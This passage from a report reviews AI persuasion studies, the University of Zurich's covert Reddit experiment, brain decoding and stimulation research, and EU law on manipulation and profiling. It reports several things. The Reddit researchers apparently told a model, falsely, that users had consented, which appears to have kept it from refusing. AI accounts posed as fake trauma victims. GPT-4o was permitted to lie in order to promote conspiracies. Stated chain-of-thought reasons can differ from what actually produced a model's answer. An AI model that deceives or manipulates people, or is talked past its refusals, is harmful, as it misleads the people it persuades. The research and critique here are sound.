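The data would be most useful to someone who has a weak model and no audience. A shop that sells through a chatbot already knows which conversations ended in a sale, and it could train a judge on those without help from safety researchers. A political group would have to pay for conversations, but 56,283 of them at £2 each would cost only about £113,000.

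### Facts and personal details

Persuasive models made many factual claims, and many of them were wrong. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The judge also made open models slightly less accurate.

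The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. The false claims probably appeared because a model trying to produce as many facts as possible runs out of good ones. Honest persuaders might therefore lose little by checking their facts, though dishonest ones would have no reason to do so.

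Personal information made AI at most one point more persuasive in the researchers' tests, although many people worry that AI will persuade them by exploiting what it knows about them. The tests included giving the model people's opinions and their reasons for them, and training models on details such as age, gender and party. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, similarly found that arguments tailored to people's values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information, among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Both kinds of argument, however, responded to the specific claim each person had made.

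A profile may add little because people tell the model what they think during the conversation anyway. Guesses about age and income from a probe or text classifier are less useful for persuading someone than they sound, but they may be more useful for deciding whom to approach.

### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

Later experiments compared AI with expert human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional charity canvassers did.

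The researchers then tried to teach 43 of the debaters with the same kind of record that had improved the small Llama model. The debaters could see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, these debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive.

The debaters' main disadvantage was speed. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage might therefore be much smaller in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words at once.

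Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

Another experiment used a real charity, Save the Children, unlike Google DeepMind's tests, in which the campaign groups were fictional. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it for years. Compared with participants who had a conversation about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

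AI can also get people to take political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment and small in the second, which compared only eight versions. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the model combine all the others.

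Records of changed opinions are of limited use to a manipulator who wants to change what people do. A judge trained on them might be good at picking messages that change minds but no better than an ordinary model at picking ones that get people to vote, donate or buy. To train a judge for that, the manipulator would need records of what people did after seeing a message. Shops and fundraisers have such records, but most researchers don't.

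The extra signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign that wanted signatures would therefore do best to find its supporters and talk to them. Surveillance tools are suited to finding them, which is a stronger reason to worry about profiles than the small effect profiles have on the arguments themselves.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

People in these studies knew they were taking part in research. In April 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been testing AI persuasion on its members without telling them. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to a news report (Ho, 2025).

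Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The Decoder reports that the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. The accounts posed as real people with relevant experience. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

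None of the members had agreed to this. But The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers' prompt told the model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers may have added this to stop the model from refusing. They said they tailored arguments using only broad traits, but their registered plan included telling the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive.

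Google DeepMind's researchers also misled people, by hiding the model's goal and inventing charities. But their participants had signed up for a study, and had to watch an explanation and pass a quiz about it before finishing. The Reddit users thought they were talking with other people, sometimes about rape or racism.

The university's review process didn't prevent this. Swissinfo reports that the researcher had presented the plan to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024, along with three studies that didn't involve AI bots. The committee's advice was not binding. The forum's moderators complained before making the experiment public, and the committee formally warned the project's leader but judged the risks to be minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing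 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts, and the university said the results would not be published.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They had a point about the science, since a paid study can't show how people respond to an AI they mistake for a human stranger. But to find out, they secretly used AI to persuade the forum's members, which is what people fear from AI persuasion, and the members bore the risk.

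The experiment is also weak evidence of how persuasive the AI was. People go to this forum to have their views challenged, a delta doesn't show how much a view changed or for how long, and some users may have been moved by an invented life story more than by the argument. The experiment is much better evidence of how easily someone can run such a campaign. The moderators learned about it because the researchers told them, which a government or company doing the same thing would not have done.

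### Will people listen, and will it last?

Most of the effects in these studies fade. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their attitude experiments after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be chance. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more likely to donate to the charity about four and a half months later.

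If the effect fades, a government that wants to change what its citizens believe would have to keep repeating its message. But a fundraiser needs the effect to last only until the donor has paid, and a campaign could hold its conversations in the week before an election.

Attention is a bigger obstacle. The conversations with the debaters and the AI typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Some evidence suggests that people don't mind such conversations. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average. However, they had already agreed to take a survey, unlike most people who receive a political message.

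A short message can also be a better way to persuade many people than a long conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model (roughly 10 points compared with 7). If twice as many people read the message as had the conversation, the message would therefore change more opinions in total, and getting someone to read 200 words is usually much easier than getting them to argue with a chatbot for several minutes.

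Companies that run popular chatbots have less trouble getting attention, because their users come to them. But in the basic-income experiment, a political subject rarely came up naturally, even over eight weeks. These companies could probably have more influence over what people buy, since people often ask chatbots for shopping advice, and Google DeepMind's model did best when people wanted help with an investment.

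### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The same methods can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a conversation of about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not significantly recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

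*Science*, which published the study, later issued a formal warning about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data, and that the researchers had not screened participants quite as they had described. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the 20% reduction remained. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two separate experiments. The finding seems sound, and it is the best evidence that a single conversation with an AI can have a lasting effect.

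AI can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of and had GPT-4o argue for or against it, with permission to lie. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against it. People thought the AI that promoted the theory gave them more new information and better arguments than the AI that argued against it.

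The truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief in the theory to below its starting level. This shows that the damage is reversible, but a real manipulator would not correct the false claims.

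Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments was a simple safeguard that helped a good deal. With that instruction, the model raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed. The remaining increase may come from true facts chosen to give a false impression. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

These safeguards protect people from a customer who misuses a company's chatbot. They offer much less protection from someone who runs their own model, because that person writes the model's instructions and can leave out the requirement to tell the truth.

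## Reading and influencing the brain

Classifiers, probes and persuasive chatbots all reach people through words. Neurotechnology, meaning devices and software that record, decode or stimulate nervous system activity, could work on people more directly. A brain decoder learns to read brain activity much as a probe learns to read a model's activations, and brain stimulation is the nearest equivalent to activation steering. Reading and steering are both far weaker in people than in models, though decoding has improved quickly.

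### How a brain decoder resembles a probe

*An fMRI Dataset for Concept Representation with Semantic Feature Annotations* describes a simple brain decoder that works much like a linear probe. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen and divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. They measured each participant's response to many words and kept the 5,000 most informative voxels. They then fitted a matrix $W$ to turn the voxel readings $x_i$ for word $i$ into a word vector $y_i$, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning:

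$$\min_W \; \sum_i \lVert y_i - W x_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second keeps the weights small, so that the decoder is less likely to learn noise. The researchers tested whether each vector the decoder predicted was closer to the right word than to a random one. For every participant, the decoder did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

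Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that a decoder's text output may mean that it picked a word from a list of candidates, transcribed exact words, or recovered only the general meaning. A decoder that is good at picking from a list can still be useless for transcribing exact words.

Decoding a brain differs from probing a model mainly at the recording stage. A probe gets every activation exactly, while a single fMRI voxel mixes the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. fMRI is also so slow that each image reflects all the words a person heard over several seconds, as *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* explains. Two other methods are fast enough to follow single words. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's tiny magnetic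 fields. But both work from outside the skull, which blurs the signal. Implanted electrodes give a much clearer signal, but only from a small patch of brain, and they require surgery.

### A decoder that needed cooperation

The best-known attempt to read continuous language without surgery is *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), by Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin. Three people each spent 16 hours in an fMRI scanner listening to stories. The researchers used the recordings to train a model that works in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting brain activity from words. To decode a new scan $R$, a language model suggested possible wordings $s$, and the system looked for the one that best satisfied

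$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \; P(R \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is how plausible the words are as English, and $P(R \mid s)$ is how well they would explain the scan.

When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". Its text matched the story's meaning better than chance 72% to 82% of the time, but more than 90% of the words were wrong. It also recovered some of the meaning when participants silently told themselves a story or watched a film without sound. The output reads smoothly because $P(s)$ is higher for plausible English, so its smoothness is not evidence that the decoder read the brain correctly.

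Tang and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could work against someone's will. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. Participants could defeat even a decoder trained on their own scans by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

The first of these protections has since weakened. In 2025 Tang and his colleague Alexander Huth adapted a decoder to new people using about an hour of scans each, recorded while they listened to stories or watched silent films. But they still had to lie motionless in a scanner and pay attention, and a prisoner who refused to do either would provide very little usable data.

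### Inner speech and a password

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people with severe paralysis who already had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Such implants normally decode attempted speech, when someone tries to move their mouth to say a word. The researchers found that imagining a word produced a similar but weaker pattern of brain activity. When participants imagined saying sentences, a decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong.

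The implants also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. When participants counted shapes on a screen, the researchers could detect the numbers in the recordings. Someone who uses an implant to talk could therefore voice a private thought by accident.

The researchers tested two safeguards. One, for people who communicate through attempted speech, was to train the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. The other, for people who prefer inner speech, was a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which the user had to imagine before the decoder would start. The system recognised the password more than 98% of the time.

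The password is a good defence against accidents but not against whoever controls the software. The electrodes record all the time, and a company or government with access to the raw signal could run a decoder that doesn't require a password.

### Typing in a scanner

Meta produced the strongest result without surgery in 2026. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had nine people wear an MEG device for ten hours each while typing a total of 22,000 sentences. Their system, Brain2Qwerty v2, finds characters in the signal, builds words from them, and then uses a language model to work out the likely sentence. It got 39% of words wrong on average. For the best participant, Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) gives a word accuracy of 78%, with at most one wrong word in more than half the sentences. Meta puts the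 word accuracy of other non-invasive methods at 8%.

Lévy, Zhang and colleagues tested the first version of Brain2Qwerty on 35 people in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025). It required the exact time of each keypress. The new version doesn't, according to i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences*.

| Study | Equipment | People | What they did | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
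| Tang and colleagues | fMRI | 3 | Listened to stories | More than 90% |
| Kunz and colleagues | Implanted electrodes | 4 | Imagined saying sentences | 26–54% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MEG | 9 | Typed sentences | 39% |

The last column can't be used to rank the decoders because their tasks are too different. Typing is especially easy to decode because each letter has its own finger movement and the person intends to type it. A keylogger can also record what a person types, at almost no cost and without errors.

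Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so going from ten hours to twenty should help about as much as going from five to ten. This is encouraging for patients, who have a reason to spend the time, but less useful for surveillance, because each improvement of the same size takes twice as much of the target's time as the last.

The equipment is another obstacle. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that the MEG scanner fills a room. Meta's system got 65% of characters wrong with EEG, the technology in consumer headsets, compared with 29% with MEG.

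Decoding is harder when people aren't typing. Yang and Duan's *Technical Report on RUNE* (2026) describes a system from Uploading Inc that uses MEG to rank candidate words. It placed the right word in its top ten 64% of the time, up from 47% for an earlier system. For EEG, *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) says that generating text reliably is still difficult without "teacher forcing", or giving the decoder the correct earlier words. Given those words, a language model can guess the next one without learning much from the brain. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Hyejeong Jo and colleagues found that several such models did about as well on random noise as on EEG. Garg found a similar problem with probes for a user's age and gender, since a simple word count could match their scores.

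Police can use EEG without decoding sentences, because brain activity tends to spike when someone recognises an important item, such as a murder weapon. Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), an essay about companies' interest in brain data, reports that police in Dubai got a suspect to confess by using iCognative, a product that looks for such spikes. Recognition doesn't prove guilt, because an innocent suspect may have seen the weapon on the news or in an earlier interview. A suspect who believes the machine works may also confess even if it doesn't.

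### Choosing words and pictures for their effect on the brain

The simplest way to change someone's brain activity is to show them something. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues tested how precisely a language model can help with this:

1. Five people read 1,000 sentences in an fMRI scanner.
2. The researchers trained a model to predict the response of the brain's language areas from the activations of GPT-2 XL, an old language model.
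3. They used it to search about 1.8 million sentences for those that should produce the strongest and weakest responses.
4. New participants read the chosen sentences.

Sentences chosen to raise activity produced a response about 86% above that of ordinary sentences, and those chosen to lower it produced a response about 98% below. This is impressive control over a part of the brain, and it worked on people whose data wasn't used to train the model. But the response measured roughly how hard the language areas were working. Odd sentences like "Buy sell signals remains a particular" raised it and plain ones like "We were sitting on the couch" lowered it, and neither kind would change anyone's opinion.

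In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) chose a more worrying target, the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions. They used models of eight people's brain responses to generate images meant to raise or lower amygdala activity, then tested the images by scanning six new people. The images meant to raise activity did so compared with neutral photographs, but no more than the best ordinary photographs the researchers could find in a collection of 72,000. The images meant to lower activity had no significant effect compared with the neutral photographs.

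Most of the images that raised activity showed faces with strong expressions, which advertisers used long before brain scanners existed. Personalised images might be more effective. In simulations, the system produced different images for different people's visual areas, but the amygdala experiment used the same images for everyone.

A system that adjusts images while recording the brain would be closer to steering. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MindPilot* with ten people wearing EEG caps. Each person memorised a target picture, and the system used their brain responses to generate pictures increasingly like it. Participants rated the later pictures as more similar to the target, though the researchers excluded four participants from some analyses because of poor recordings.

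In a separate task, the researchers tried to make people feel happier. Average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds, on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). The system used only these ratings, not EEG. Someone who wants to find pictures that affect people's mood can therefore just ask them, or watch what they click on.

### Stimulating the brain

The closest match to activation steering comes from an experiment on mice. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his team at Columbia University trained mice to lick a water spout when they saw stripes moving up and down, and to stop when the stripes moved sideways. The researchers recorded which neurons responded to each pattern, then turned off the screen and used lasers to activate the same neurons. According to Huxiu, the mice licked as often and for as long as when they saw real stripes. Yuste expects researchers will be able to do the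 same to people.

In the experiment, as in steering, the researchers found the activity that goes with a particular state and then reproduced it. But they induced a simple image that the mice already knew and had been trained to associate with licking. The method also requires genetically modifying neurons to respond to light, so nobody could use it on a person without that person noticing.

The nearest result in people came from Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009), who applied electric current to the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When the current went to the parietal cortex, patients felt a strong urge to move a body part, such as a hand or their lips, and with a stronger current they believed they had moved when they hadn't. When it went to the premotor cortex, other patients moved but denied having done so. The parietal result shows that stimulation can produce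 intentions as well as movements, but the surgeons could not produce any intention they wanted, such as an intention to vote for someone.

Methods that work from outside the skull are cruder. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses magnetic pulses to activate an area of brain a centimetre or more across, affecting millions of neurons regardless of what they represent. Steering an AI model, by contrast, changes thousands of activations by exactly the amounts that represent a concept. Neuroscientists don't know which neurons hold a particular belief, and even if they did, a magnetic coil couldn't target only those neurons.

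These methods can still change how people feel. In a trial by Eleanor Cole and colleagues (2022), 29 people with depression that had resisted treatment received five days of intensive TMS or a fake version. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by 52.5% on average with the real treatment and by 11.1% with the fake one.

The evidence that passing a weak electric current through the scalp treats depression is more mixed. Gerrit Burkhardt and colleagues (2023) found it no better than a fake treatment in 160 people who were also taking antidepressants. In a trial by Rachel Woodham and colleagues (2024), 174 people used a device at home, and 45% of those with a working device recovered from their depression, compared with 22% of those whose device was inactive. A government could force such treatments on people, but it couldn't use them to plant an opinion.

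### Testing adverts on a simulated brain

Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts how people's brains will respond to a video, sound recording or text. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues built and tested it using more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026). Its predictions matched a group's average response better than most individual people's scans did, partly because each scan contains a lot of noise. Advertisers usually care about the average response too, and anyone can download the model.

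People have already used the model to design media, though on a small scale. *How I turned Meta AI's brain scanner model* describes a tool that judges web pages before publication, and *Ad Brain Scorer* rates adverts for qualities such as emotional engagement and memorability. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* reports that a free Windows app suggests which slow parts of a video to cut. About a month after the model's release, Hollow Labs' *TRIBE v2* found that marketers were hardly using it. Commercial interest continues, and in November 2026 Sostav's *ИИ-модель предсказывает реакцию зрителей на рекламу на основе данных нейроисследований* reported that Neiry Research had built a service that uses ten years of brain research to predict viewers' reactions to adverts.

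There is little reason to think that such tools work. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) ran a TRIBE model on 48 YouTube videos and compared the predicted brain activity with the moments viewers replayed most. After they adjusted for position in the video, the correlation was 0.06, which could easily be chance. The loudness of the soundtrack correlated about as well, at 0.04. The predictions also didn't identify the videos with the most views or likes, but all 48 were already popular, so this was a weak test.

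At one point, a program trained on the predicted brain activity reached a much higher correlation, 0.47, but it had only learned the general shape of replay graphs. A program that ignored the brain predictions and copied the average graph did equally well. Someone selling one of these tools could report the 0.47 in good faith as evidence that it works.

Other studies have done better with real brain recordings, using activity in reward areas to predict which songs or crowdfunding projects would succeed. Those areas lie deep in the brain, but the model that Sahu and Pandey tested predicts only surface activity. Averaging across people may also remove the differences that matter for behaviour.

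A future brain model could be more useful, and researchers already know how to optimise content using one. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) generated images to activate chosen regions of the simulated brain. But YouTube already has data on which moments people replay, so it doesn't need a model to predict them. A brain model would help an advertiser most before anyone has seen the advert, and even then it would have to be more useful than showing two versions to a few hundred people.

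### Do people need new rights over their minds?

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno (2017) argued that existing human rights don't protect the mind well enough, and proposed four new ones. Mental privacy protects people's thoughts, and the brain data that reveal them, from others. Mental integrity protects people from harmful interference with their minds. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to use neurotechnology or refuse it. Psychological continuity protects people's sense of being the same person over time.

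*The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), by the legal scholar Nita Farahany, centers on cognitive liberty. She would protect it largely by updating the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination.

In *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022), Jan Christoph Bublitz, also a legal scholar, criticises a later list of five new rights promoted by Yuste's Neurorights Initiative. He argues that adding rights whenever a new technology appears weakens all rights, and that the proposals treat the brain as special without good reason. International law already protects freedom of thought absolutely, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already mentions mental integrity. But Bublitz doesn't think the mind needs less protection, and has argued elsewhere that some ways of interfering with people's minds should be crimes.

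Farahany and Bublitz both rely heavily on existing rights, so their positions are closer than the labels imply. The remaining dispute is whether courts will apply old rights to new devices without being told to. Courts have rarely had to decide what freedom of thought means in practice, which supports the case for something more explicit. But a vaguely defined new right would leave judges with the same problem. An ordinary law specifying what employers, police and companies may do with a headset would probably protect people sooner than either approach.

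### Should brain data have more protection than text?

The case for giving brain data special protection is strongest when the data is collected, because people can't choose which signals their brain produces the way they can choose what to write down. A company that keeps raw EEG data could also run a better decoder on it in ten years, so people who agree to a recording can't know what it might eventually reveal.

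At present, though, ordinary text reveals much more about a person than an EEG headset does. GPT-4 could infer a Reddit user's age, income or location from posts, while EEG can't reliably turn brain activity into sentences. ChatGPT stored that one user feared failure, which is as private as almost anything a brain scanner could find. An employer who used that fear against someone would do the same harm whether it came from a chat or a headset.

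Solove's *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) argues that protecting neural data is not enough to protect the mind. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) favours laws on how people use brain data, partly because these would leave basic research alone. That approach is right for harmful uses. A ban on firing someone over a guess about their mental health, for example, should cover guesses from any source. But collecting brain data still needs its own rules, because nobody should have to wear a brain scanner to keep a job or during police questioning, even if the scanner works badly.

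Companies are already collecting brain data. Huxiu cites a Neurorights Foundation survey of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. All but one had unrestricted access to their users' brain data, two thirds could share it with others, and two had sold some.

### Laws on brain data

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology is the first global standard on the subject. *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy* (Debnath, 2026) reports that UNESCO's member states adopted it in Samarkand on 11 November 2025. The recommendation warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity and advises against non-medical use on children. It also covers non-neural data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer a mental state. It doesn't bind governments, so its effect depends on whether they pass their own laws.

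Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. The first major test came from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had supported the change. He bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and found that he couldn't export his own brain data from Emotiv's servers without a paid licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. The court held that using the data for research required his specific consent, even after Emotiv had removed his name.

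The ruling shows that a court can enforce protection for brain data. But the court also relied on the ordinary right to privacy and on Chile's existing rules for scientific research, so Girardi might have won without the amendment.

In the United States, several states have added brain data to existing privacy laws, and their definitions differ:

| State | Year passed | Main rule or limit |
|---|---|---|
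| Colorado | 2024 | Covers brain data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California | 2024 | Excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of data |
| Montana | 2025 | Adds brain data to a law on genetic privacy |
| Connecticut | 2025 | Covers the central nervous system only |

A wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm falls under California's law but not Connecticut's definition of neural data. A headset company in Colorado could argue that the state's rule doesn't apply because it uses brain data to measure attention, not to identify anyone. California's exclusion means its neural data rules don't apply when a chatbot infers from a conversation that someone is depressed, though other privacy rules may.

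There is no equivalent federal law. In September 2025 Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the MIND Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study brain data and recommend rules, but would itself give people few new protections. Antonopoulos wrote in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* in November 2026 that protection still comes from a mix of agencies and general rules. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive uses of brain data, but only case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices.

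International bodies are also asking for limits. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published a paper on governing brain data in October 2026, according to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*. The same month, a United Nations report warned that recordings from a gaming headset could one day be used as evidence against the person who wore it, according to dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026). This could happen without a decoder that reads thoughts, as long as a company had kept the recording and an expert was willing to interpret it.

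## Laws and contracts that limit use on people

Some laws now cover brain data specifically, but most of the uses described so far involve ordinary text, which falls under more general rules. In the European Union, the AI Act bans a few uses and data protection law limits many more. American law depends mainly on who is watching, and it restricts the police much more than employers. Where the law allows a use, the only remaining obstacle may be an AI company's contract with its customer. In 2026, one such contract led to two court cases between Anthropic and the US government.

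### What the EU's AI Act bans

The AI Act is a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some uses. A large company that breaks this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the company need not have intended it. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not manipulation in itself. A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty, and it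 also has a harm condition.

The harm condition excludes many deceptive uses. If a travel company steers its chatbot to deny that direct flights to Hawaii exist, it deceives its customers, but the harm from taking a worse flight is probably too small to count. Consumer law would be more useful there. A chatbot that tricks pensioners into putting their savings into a bad fund is a much clearer case. One model in Google DeepMind's tests is harder to classify. It had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone, and it persuaded people nearly as well as the openly manipulative version. A regulator would have to argue that hiding the goal was itself a deceptive technique.

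Article 5 also forbids using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban applies even if no harm results. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, limit it to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. An employer therefore may not use AI to infer anger from the rhythm of someone's typing, but this ban doesn't cover inferring it from the words, which usually reveal more. Under the guidelines, the exceptions are also narrow, so an employer can't justify a general system for detecting burnout as a safety measure.

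The ban on predicting crime covers assessments of a person's risk of offending "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality. It doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Police may not put a man on a list of likely burglars just because of his age, debts and neighbourhood, but because of the word "solely", they could argue that they also used something else. A threat typed into a chatbot is something the user did, so the ban probably doesn't stop an AI company from reporting it.

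None of the Act applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The limits on an intelligence agency searching a population's messages therefore come from national law and human rights law.

Enforcement started slowly. National authorities could impose fines from 2 August 2025, but many countries missed the same deadline for naming those authorities. Anyone can complain to them, though the Act itself gives victims no right to compensation. Some of the best-known penalties for similar conduct came from older data protection law. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000) over software that analysed emotions in recorded customer calls.

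A longer list of uses is classed as "high-risk" but not banned, including monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour and several uses by police and schools. Companies that sell such systems must test their accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Employers must tell workers before using one. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The amendment did not postpone the Article 5 bans, and it added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people.

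### Europe's data protection rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much of what the AI Act leaves out. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, behaviour or "reliability". This includes both a text classifier that predicts a Reddit user's income and a probe that estimates a user's apparent age from a model's activations, if the company can link the probe's result to that user.

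Profiling is legal if the company has a valid reason, tells people about it and doesn't collect more than it needs. The rules are much stricter for sensitive facts such as political opinions, religion, health and trade union membership. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that these stricter rules also cover information that reveals such a fact indirectly. A company therefore can't avoid them by having a model infer that someone is ill instead of asking.

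Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

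In 2025 the same court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. Language models make that explanation difficult to give. A model can easily write a reason for a score, but tests of chain-of-thought monitoring have found that the stated reason may not be what produced the answer.

Data protection authorities can impose large fines. In 2020 Hamburg's authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at its Nuremberg service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The managers had learned much of this in conversation. A language model with access to staff messages could compile similar notes on every employee.

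### Company records and the US Constitution

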